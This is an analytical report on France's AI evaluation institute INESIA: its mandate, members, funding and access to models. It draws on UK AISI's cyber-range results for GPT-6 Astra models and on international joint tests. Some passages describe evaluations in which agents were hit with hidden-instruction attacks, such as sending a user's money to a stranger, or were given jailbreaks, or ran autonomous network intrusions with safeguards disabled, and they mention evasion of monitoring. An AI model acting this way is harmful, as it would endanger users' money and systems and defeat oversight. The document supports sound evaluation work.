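# Should France's AI institute INESIA focus on catastrophic risk from frontier models?

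## What INESIA is and what it was created to do

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is the French state's institute for testing AI systems and studying how secure they are. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI and digital affairs, announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. Two government bodies steer it: the SGDSN, the secretariat under the prime minister that coordinates defence and national security, and the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business and industrial policy. Four existing public organisations carry out its work.

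By creating INESIA, France joined a group of national institutes that governments had set up in response to the most powerful AI models. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as technical organisations dedicated to understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI, and counts France as the first EU member state to join. But the French government gave INESIA a broader brief, which includes helping regulators and testing ordinary AI systems. This raises the question of whether INESIA should put catastrophic risk from the most capable models first (a frontier-risk mandate) or prioritise reliability, cybersecurity, help to regulators and public confidence (a trust and security mandate).

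### Terms, and a problem of translation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks on vital systems or loss of human control over AI. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it works or how well its safeguards hold. An AI safety institute is a public body that runs such tests on advanced models and advises its government on their risks. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in making AI models and is trying to gain influence in AI security instead.

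When a French text gives INESIA "systemic risks" to analyse, these are not necessarily catastrophic risks. Systemic risk is a legal term in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It includes serious damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, with or without casualties. Some French texts use the term more loosely. In *AI* (2024), an expert report on national strategy, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission called AI a source of systemic risk mainly because a few countries, companies or individuals might end up controlling the technology.

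The institute's name is similarly ambiguous. The French word "sécurité" can mean "safety", as in *sécurité routière* (road safety), or "security", as in *sécurité nationale* (national security). Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an English-language notice from the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, uses both meanings. It describes INESIA as an institute for the "evaluation and safety" of AI in one paragraph and for "assessing and securing" it in another. English speakers may take "safety" to mean work on dangerous capabilities and "security" to mean protection against hackers, but the French name doesn't specify either.

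### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of a French evaluation body is older than the international commitment that led to INESIA. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, discussed it in an April 2023 note. Its paper *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (January 2024) went further, calling for an evaluation centre that would eventually lead to a French AI authority.

Two months later the AI Commission agreed about the testing but not about the authority. Its case for a national evaluation capacity started from everyday failures. Chatbots invent facts, and poorly controlled systems can discriminate, leak personal information from their training data or threaten their users. Companies selling AI needed to show that their precautions worked, buyers in fields such as health and recruitment wanted proof, and the AI Act was about to require formal checks on "high-risk" systems before sale.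 The Commission warned that many markets could stay closed to AI without agreed standards for what counts as, for example, a reliable medical AI. It therefore recommended a public and private "evaluation ecosystem" that would work close to actual uses.

The Commission advised against handing all of the AI Act to one body, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". It argued that a single authority would make the French system less resilient, and that the regulators of medicine, finance or consumer goods would never build up their own competence in AI. It wanted those regulators to keep their fields and draw on pooled testing resources. INESIA looks much more like this design than like Institut Montaigne's authority. The Commission's reasons concern trust, market access and the skills of regulators. The closest they come to a frontier risk is a call for tools to detect cyberattacks carried out on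 or with AI models. This is unsurprising, since the Commission dismissed talk of AI ending humanity.

The push from abroad began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI safety summit. According to the Commission, discussion of existential risk dominated the summit, and France argued for giving the benefits equal attention. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, France and ten other signatories, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, adopted a declaration on international cooperation and agreed to create a network of national AI safety institutes. *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025), a lawyer's note on the Paris summit, describes INESIA as fulfilling that commitment, and the government also cited the Seoul Declaration when it announced the institute.

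Governments formed the Network in November 2024, and France joined before it had an AI safety institute. Eight weeks before INESIA launched, ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), a review of the national AI strategy, listed France as the only EU member state in the Network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". This order of events suggests that INESIA was created partly to represent France internationally.

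### The launch and the legal form

The launch announcement contains both sides of the later argument. In the passages that Campus France quotes, the economy ministry spoke of "guaranteeing national security in this field", but also of supporting the growth of AI and providing a framework for its use in medicine, education, industry and information. A week later, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle published the government's strategy dossier, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). In the preface, the prime minister, François Bayrou, presented the institute as a way to create public trust.

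INESIA has no legal personality. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at Inria, the national research institute for computer science, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the state created no new entity and that the institute is a way for existing bodies to work under a common strategy. INESIA therefore cannot sign a contract, own equipment or employ anyone in its own name, so one of its members or the state must do so. In their accounts of the launch, the government, Inria and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, name the steering bodies but no director, and give no budget for the institute itself. LNE (2025) mentions support from France 2030, the state's investment plan. INESIA is not a regulator. De Giovanni describes its task as centralising expertise that France already had.

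### Three missions, in three versions

According to the government dossier of 6 February 2025, INESIA is to analyse systemic risks in the field of national security, help implement AI regulation, and evaluate the performance and "sûreté de fonctionnement" of AI models. *Sûreté de fonctionnement* is an engineering term, usually translated as "dependability", for whether a system keeps working without breaking down or causing accidents. Two of INESIA's four members described these three missions differently, and translation alone does not explain the differences.

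| Account | Large-scale risk | Regulation | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle | Analysis of systemic risks in the field of national security | Support for putting AI regulation into effect | Evaluation of the performance and dependability of AI models |
| LNE | "Securing advanced models" | Regulation support | Evaluation of the reliability and performance of AI models |
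| Inria | Not listed as a separate mission | Support for the regulator in applying the AI Act | Evaluation and comparison of systems, with new benchmarks where needed |

Only LNE's version singles out advanced models, though "securing" a model could equally mean protecting it from theft and tampering or protecting the public from it. Le Voyer put a research programme led by Inria first. He said the "major difference" from other safety institutes was that INESIA works within the AI Act and does not deal only with security. It would cover the whole range of systems that the Act regulates, "not just generative or advanced systems". Proposals for INESIA to specialise in frontier models therefore conflict with how one of its members promoted it at the launch.

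Catastrophic risk fits most easily into the first field of the government's version. An AI-aided attack on the power grid is a systemic risk and a matter of national security on any reading, as is a model that helps someone build a weapon. Loss of human control over AI is harder to place. A government could well treat it as a threat to national security, but the wording does not mention it, and a narrow reading would limit INESIA to what hostile states and criminals might do with AI. The same field could also cover lesser harms, such as disinformation campaigns.

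Support for regulation leaves far less room for work on catastrophic risk. Le Voyer tied this support to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. A system counts as high-risk because of its use, for example sorting job applications, and not because the model inside it is unusually capable. The Act has separate rules for the most capable models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with them. French authorities do a different kind of work. In their draft plan *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025), the consumer-protection directorate (DGCCRF) and the DGE divided the Act's prohibitions among national regulators, with manipulative techniques going to the DGCCRF and the broadcasting regulator, and emotion recognition at work to the data-protection authority. One exception is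 AI in critical infrastructure, where a failure could do damage on a very large scale. Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* lists senior defence and security officials in two ministries as responsible for those systems.

The third field, performance and dependability, does not call for work on catastrophic risk but could build skills for it. One of the first projects Le Voyer announced was a public ranking of language models on tasks in French, including questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. A good score there does not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but testing for that uses much the same method. In both cases, evaluators write tasks, run several models on them under equal conditions and compare the results.

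### What the steering bodies and members bring

Each of the two steering bodies is closer to one of the two mandates. The SGDSN deals with threats to the country, while the DGE deals with the growth of French business. Under the draft plan, the DGE would also coordinate strategy for the AI Act in France and represent France on the European board where member states discuss the Act. Neither body could drop its main concern to suit the other, so a joint institute was always likely to be given a brief that combined both.

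The state created ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, in 2009 and placed it under the head of the SGDSN. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) defines it as the national authority for cybersecurity and cyberdefence. Its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides its work on AI into protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend networks, and preparing for attackers who use AI to automate and vary their attacks. Of all the regular work done by INESIA's members, this last part comes closest to dealing with a catastrophic risk. ANSSI takes a risk-based approach to all this work and has published security recommendations for generative AI.

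Inria provides the researchers and leads the research programme. It also runs RegalIA, which builds tools to detect how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, described the institute as a neutral actor with a duty to study the limits and social effects of AI. He argued that a model must be evaluated before anyone can tell companies or the public whether and how to use it.

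LNE has the longest record in testing. It reports more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, image processing and robotics. This record shows that it can test many kinds of product consistently. It is weaker evidence that LNE is ready to test frontier models, because most of those years came before such models existed, and testing a robot's vision involves different problems from testing whether a chatbot can plan a network intrusion.

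PEReN, the state's technical service for digital regulation, helps regulators examine platforms and their algorithms, and has already worked with Inria on RegalIA. With ANSSI, it will also support the authorities that check compliance with the AI Act, according to Mondaq. Le Voyer said that Inria had been working with ANSSI, LNE and PEReN on evaluation for more than a year before the launch, so the government was giving an existing partnership a name and a common direction. The four cover cybersecurity well, but none specialises in biological or chemical weapons, the other danger that evaluators of frontier models commonly test for.

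### A research roadmap

The research programme that Le Voyer put first among INESIA's missions seems to have taken shape in 2026. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the French scientific information service LaLIST, reported on 1 October that Inria was launching a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the security and reliability of AI systems, and called it a scientific roadmap for the field. Security and reliability match the broad brief of 2025 rather than a turn towards catastrophic risk, though research on security could include dangerous capabilities. Because the programme is Inria's own, it shows the priorities of the research member, which may differ from what the SGDSN would choose for the work on national security.

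## What INESIA can do with its staff, money and access to models

Evaluating a frontier model for catastrophic risk requires access to the model, experts in the relevant danger, secure computers, and a test hard enough to bring out everything the model can do. It also requires a threshold for judging how serious a score is, and someone who will act on the result. A British test published in December 2026 shows how these elements work together and how much of the evaluation INESIA's members could do.

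### The British test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports how two OpenAI models did on AISI's hardest range, a company network called Zero Energy. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British counterpart of ANSSI, when building its recent ranges. It gave Zero Energy stronger security controls than its earlier range and didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers hadn't put there for them. The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

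GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used for comparison, failed every time. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, on a small and weakly defended network.

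Twelve successes in a row on the same network are fairly strong evidence that the model is reliable there. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded in only 78% of attempts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak. But the streak is only weak evidence of how the model would do on a different network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives other reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability, but doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

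The missing security team matters more given *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of the earlier of the two models by Irregular, a private evaluator. On evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. AISI therefore measured great progress on a network that nobody was monitoring for intruders, but Irregular found almost no progress in the evasion skills an intruder would need on a monitored network.

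### Access to the model

The weakest access evaluators can have is to the public version of a model, which anyone can test. A refusal there shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them. To find out, evaluators need a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. The strongest access is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because evaluators can then run and retrain the model on their own machines.

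A bad test result before release can still lead a developer to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, but after release it mostly helps defenders prepare. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra when the model was already available to the public, although the institute may have shared them with OpenAI or the British government earlier.

INESIA has not announced an agreement with any developer for access before release or with safeguards off. It can't sign contracts itself, so whoever signed for it would be responsible for protecting the developer's secrets across four organisations. Even a large public body may not get access promptly. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, but had started late.

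INESIA can access Mistral Large 4 without anyone's permission because Mistral, the leading French AI company, has released the weights of this model, its most advanced. Rakt (2026), in *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?*, welcomes the release because the model is good at coding and lets France find and repair software flaws without depending on American or Chinese technology.

That is also a reason to test it. A model that can find flaws for a defender may also find them for an attacker, who can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Mistral can't recall the copies. Because the weights are available, INESIA could run a full evaluation of Mistral Large 4 without having to negotiate access. Its members would get practice, but the French government would not learn what the strongest American models can do.

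### Experts and secure computers

Different dangers require different experts to evaluate them. Evaluating cyberattacks takes people who know how real networks fail, can build a realistic test network and can tell an original attack from a lucky one. ANSSI has such people. The 2026 budget bill gave the agency 668 posts, though these cover all its duties, including protecting government systems and responding to attacks. Moving one post in twenty to frontier evaluation would create a respectable team of 33 people, but leave fewer for that other work.

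ANSSI's AI specialists are already busy. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that the agency was in heavy demand to assess products and systems with AI built into them. Most of this work probably tests whether a product can withstand an attack, while a frontier evaluation tests whether a model can carry one out. The knowledge overlaps, but a team that certifies products would need new tests and tools to evaluate frontier models.

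For biological and chemical weapons, evaluators need scientists who can judge whether a model's advice would work and how much it adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere. None of INESIA's members specialises in this, so the institute would have to borrow experts from other parts of the state, which the SGDSN is well placed to arrange. Tests for loss of human control need researchers who study how models behave when they have goals and their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. Inria's researchers are the most natural candidates for this work.

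Secure computing keeps a model that is attempting cyberattacks during a test away from real networks. It also protects the results, which may include working attacks or dangerous scientific advice. ANSSI has the expertise to isolate a test network. INESIA has not disclosed what machines it can use, or whether all four members could see sensitive results on a shared system.

The cost of running the models is a minor obstacle, at least for cyber tests, since twelve runs at the median British price come to about $2,000. The main expense is the staff needed to build a cyber range, keep it hard enough to test new models and check what happened in each run. AISI needed a much harder range within eight months of the first success on its old one, so an institute that built one good test and moved on to other work would soon be left without a useful test.

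### A test that brings out the model's full ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. Evaluators try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, by giving it software to work with, letting it plan over many hours and running it several times. Repetition matters because an attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 10% of its runs will probably fail a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

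The choice of task matters just as much. Irregular's shorter tasks showed only a modest improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because Sol had already solved most of them. Sol scored 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in vulnerability research and exploitation, while Astra scored 100% in both. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

The two evaluators also differed on the most important question, which is whether GPT-6 Astra can break into hardened targets. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI saw the model get through a hardened network every time it finished a run. The disagreement may come from different ideas of "hardened", from the setup error in AISI's test or from the way each team ran the model. A government that relied on only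 one evaluator would have judged the danger differently depending on which one it chose, which is a good argument for having more than one competent public tester.

According to La Lettre, ANSSI issued a tender in August 2026 for an independent second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, intended for a working group called Sepia. Seeking outside review is sensible for any testing body, but the tender also suggests that ANSSI had not fully settled its approach eighteen months after INESIA's launch.

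ANSSI is the most plausible of the four members to lead a test like the British one. LNE could contribute its experience of running many systems under identical conditions and judging how far to trust the scores. Inria could work on elicitation, and PEReN could help build the software that runs the model and records its actions. In Britain, a cyber agency advises, and an evaluation institute builds the ranges and runs the models. ANSSI is the French counterpart of the cyber agency, but for the institute's work INESIA relies on staff who belong to four employers and have other duties. It has not disclosed how many of them work on frontier models.

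### A threshold that gives the score meaning

Twelve out of twelve is an alarming score only if the test resembles something dangerous. A threshold makes that connection by stating in advance what ability would be unacceptable without further precautions. OpenAI has one in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

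- It can find previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level because preliminary test results were so strong. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one step lower, at "High". AISI later said its own results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition. Success on one simulated network can't show that a model meets the first, which concerns many real systems.

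The exchange also shows that a public evaluator can add independent evidence. OpenAI had a threshold and some doubts about its own model, and AISI gave it evidence from a test the company had not designed. INESIA could do the same with developers' existing thresholds, but companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. None of the three missions the French government gave INESIA includes a French threshold. Setting one would be a political decision as well as a technical one, because it means deciding how much risk the country will accept. The SGDSN and the DGE could easily disagree about that.

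### Someone who acts on the result

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by publicly telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The NCSC had also advised on the test.

This is probably the step for which INESIA is best equipped. ANSSI could issue the same warning in France, and it belongs to both INESIA and the SGDSN, so it could easily pass on a worrying result. The result could also reach the president, because the SGDSN prepares the meetings of the defence council, where he and senior ministers decide security policy. Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire meeting of the council to AI on 14 October 2026, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026).

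The government has more power over its own departments than over companies. *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (Boero, 2026) describes prime minister Sébastien Lecornu's cybersecurity plan, which sets a minimum cybersecurity budget for every ministry from 2027. The plan followed several large cyberattacks in 2026 and also strengthens companies' obligations. But a month earlier, as Loupia noted, the bill to apply the EU's main cybersecurity rules for companies in France was still waiting for a debate in the full National Assembly, almost two years after the EU's deadline. A warning from INESIA would have reached many firms before they had any legal duty to act on it. INESIA also has no power to order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

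### The money

INESIA has no published budget of its own. The 2026 budget bill gave the SGDSN €318 million. Like ANSSI's 668 posts, that figure covers everything the body does, so it doesn't show how much goes to AI evaluation.

Larger sums for AI have mostly gone elsewhere. In June 2026 Lecornu announced an extra €655 million under France 2030. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), the money is for infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. Lecornu did not mention evaluation, though it could get a share as research. In October, Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find the €655 million in the 2027 budget bill. The bill has no article on AI, although the government was creating an AI authority called ARIANE. The November cybersecurity plan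 includes a further €200 million for AI.

The emphasis on spreading AI is older than INESIA. According to the Court of Auditors' report on the national AI strategy, the state invested €1.1 billion in the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, to spread AI through the economy. The Court criticised the government for launching that phase without a prior evaluation. It also found that progress on defence and security, a first-phase priority, had been less clear than the first phase's main achievements.

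The only sum plainly meant for AI evaluation is Inria's €13.5 million programme. LaLIST reports that the programme falls under France 2030 and that Inria runs it as a "programme agency", a body that organises national research in its field. The money therefore funds research on how to evaluate AI systems, not a permanent team to test each new model. INESIA can use the resulting methods, but the programme does not give the institute a budget.

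The founding budgets of the British and Canadian institutes are the nearest comparison, although each sum covers something different.

| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inria's evaluation programme (2026) | €13.5 million | Research on evaluating the security and reliability of AI systems |
| British AI taskforce (2023) | £100 million | Initial funding for the team that became AISI |
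| Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | C$50 million over five years | Creation of the institute and its research |

Canada's funding comes to C$10 million a year, or roughly €6 million. If Inria spread its programme over the same five years, it would spend €2.7 million a year, less than half as much. This comparison understates the French effort, because ANSSI, LNE, PEReN and Inria pay their staff from their own budgets. Even so, Canada is probably the more realistic model for INESIA. An institute with a few million euros a year could run a serious programme on one danger, such as cyberattacks, but would struggle to cover biology and loss of control to the same standard.

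### What INESIA has published

INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama. That was 22 months after the government announced the institute and six days after AISI released its Zero Energy results. How far the work advances a frontier-risk mandate depends on which models INESIA tested, how intensively it tested them and whether their safeguards were on.

Despite the late start, the French state had already spoken about what AI can do through INESIA's members, which also publish under their own names. After several papers reported AI advances on mathematical problems, ANSSI issued an official opinion on what those advances mean for cryptography, which relies on certain problems being too hard to solve. This kind of work requires specialists who can read a new result and tell the government and companies whether their encryption is still safe. ANSSI already has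 these specialists, and they need no special access to a model to do it.

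## How INESIA fits with foreign institutes and the European AI Office

With so little money of its own, INESIA has good reason to skip any test that someone else already runs well and will share. The obvious sources of such tests are the Network, in which ten governments and public bodies compare their methods, and the AI Office in Brussels, which supervises the most capable models for the whole EU.

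### From safety to measurement

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their *Mission statement* (2024) they called themselves technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

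Germany and Italy had also signed the Seoul statement on which the Network is based, and both were potential members. But in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The membership had not changed when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, so France was still the only EU country with its own seat alongside the EU's.

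After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members changed its focus and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, discusses public trust, adoption and keeping the science up to date, but doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

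This brought the Network closer to INESIA's brief. LNE routinely measures whether systems work as promised, and membership in the Network no longer suggests that a country prioritizes the worst dangers. Members also have national aims. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent body, NIST (2026), wrote that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

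### The joint tests

The Network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran them | France's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (language tests) | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia; the UK ran the cyber tests | Marking and analysis of French answers; an in-house cyber test |
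| Agents, July 2025 | Anonymised | Singapore, the UK, Australia and the AI Office; France and Korea ran variations | New tasks, its own test run, French translation and marking |

In the language exercise, Singapore tested the two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. One of the two models came from Mistral, but Singapore ran the tests and French experts marked the French answers.

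France did more in the exercise on agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cyberattacks.

For the first part, Singapore gave 156 tasks per language to a larger closed model and a smaller open one. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle carelessly. France supplied 13 of the fraud tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of hidden instructions.

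The agents did badly. Across languages, the larger model passed an average of 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%. But a "fail" could also mean that the agent refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools, so these figures don't separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. The larger model passed 51% of tasks in French, compared with 60% in English by the French team's count, or 57% according to another part of the report. With 156 tasks and a single run, either gap could be due to chance. The smaller model did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). The French team found no clear pattern in when a model would refuse in one language and comply in the other.

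France's more useful contribution was to the method. Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and across languages they disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41% of cases. The judges first had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France wrote a prompt that dropped this step and asked whether the agent's tools had failed. The answer helps to distinguish an agent that is willing to do harm from one that is also able to, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. As a proof of concept, France tried the prompt in a full run on a model hosted on its own machines.

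The cyber part is closer to a frontier-risk mandate, and the report lists no French role in it. AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, and Kenya, Canada and Korea helped with the analysis. The choice of exercises affected the success rate more than any setting the testers varied. One model often hit its token limit on the harder set, but doubling the limit hardly helped. That result may not hold for the much stronger agents of 2026.

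*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the recorded roles of all ten members. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. France designed new parts of two exercises but ran models in only one, while Canada and Kenya never ran any. Money doesn't fully explain the difference, since Canada is rich. The records can't show whether a country chose a smaller role or had to accept one.

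### What the members agree on

In February 2026, before the AI summit in India, the Network set out eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in ordinary use. They should check the results for faults, state how uncertain they are and report each test separately. The main findings should make sense to non-specialists, and tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

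The members left five questions open:

- Should every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators put first when money, people and time are short?
- How much should they publish, if details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

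INESIA took on the second question and published its answer around the time of the Seoul meeting. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that answer. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. INESIA's answer came out about five months before its publications of 7 December 2026, so those were its first only if its work for the Network is excluded.

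The Network also finished its first practical guide in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It explains how to choose existing tests that a computer can mark, how to draw out a model's full ability and how to find errors in the results. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, assessment by subject experts, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, building new tests or interpreting scores. A frontier evaluation needs most of these. The guide would help INESIA rank models on French tasks, but not build a cyber range. The members plan to look at agents next.

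### Who can demand what in Europe

The AI Office has legal powers that membership in the Network does not give. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide information, and can request access to the model to evaluate it. It can fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, which might allow French specialists to take part.

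INESIA isn't a regulator and has no comparable power. If a developer refuses a request, the institute can only keep asking or hope that Brussels acts.

The AI Office also has some practical experience of testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that it was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in July 2025. Adan and colleagues found that others had designed those tests, so the exercise doesn't show whether the AI Office could build a hard test itself.

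### The wait for Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 shows how much access these arrangements give a European public body that wants to test a dangerous model. Anthropic released it in June 2026 only to approved partners because of its hacking abilities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access by 10 September. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

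BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of talks in its headline but dates them from June in the text. The five months probably start in April, when Anthropic presented the first Mythos model. ENISA received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September with improvements in cybersecurity and biology.

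Article 55 of the AI Act, which BDM links to ENISA's access to the model, sets out developers' duties and does not give ENISA a right to access models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier attributed the access to constructive engagement with Anthropic. Europe therefore seems to have gained access by negotiating, although the AI Office's powers may have helped indirectly.

The US government had meanwhile shown that it could cut off foreign access to American models entirely. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Coup de tonnerre* that on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The government cited national security after the discovery of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic complied but disputed the order. According to BDM, the measure cut off foreign users, and the government later lifted it.

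No French public body has announced access to Mythos 5, before or after ENISA got it, though ANSSI could have had it in confidence. The French organisations that publicly showed an interest were companies. Clubic's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reported in June that the telecoms operator Orange and the bank Crédit Agricole wanted it. ENISA's access may not help French agencies, since neither ENISA nor the Commission has said whether national agencies may use the model or see the full results.

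### The partnership with London

France also has a direct link to the British institute. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* describes a partnership with Inria to advance AI safety research. The partnership dates from February 2024, a year before INESIA existed, so it belongs to Inria, an INESIA member, rather than to INESIA itself.

The Network's reports show little sign that France and the UK work together especially closely. France contributed an in-house cyber test to the February 2025 exercise, in which the UK led the cyber work. Five months later, the two countries worked on different parts of the agent exercise. Neither has announced a joint evaluation of a frontier model, though researchers may well have exchanged methods without publishing anything under the partnership's name.

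### Does France need its own frontier testers?

It is easy to argue that INESIA should leave this work to others. A model's ability to break into company networks doesn't depend on the country, so British test results apply to France too. AISI has the staff, cyber ranges and access to models, and French officials can read its published results for free. The AI Office can use its legal powers on France's behalf. If INESIA built its own version of Zero Energy, it would take scarce specialists away from ANSSI to learn something the British already know. INESIA could instead do work that no foreign institute will do for it, such as helping French regulators.

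This argument assumes that others will share what they find, but they will share only some of it. The Canadian institute's paper for the Network favours openness in general but supports withholding sensitive details on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That is sensible, but public reports will therefore give the least detail on the greatest dangers. A government with no testers of its own has little to offer in exchange for the withheld details, and may not know what to ask for.

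It also depends on France being able to tell whether the others are right. AISI and Irregular reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets, and a reader of both reports can't tell which is right without knowing how such tests go wrong. Adan and colleagues provide some support for building that ability at home. In the 12 African projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, money and model access behind it never got beyond partial independence. This finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test, and France is far richer than most of the institutions in the sample. Still, the definition is reasonable for a state that wants to check a claim about its own security.

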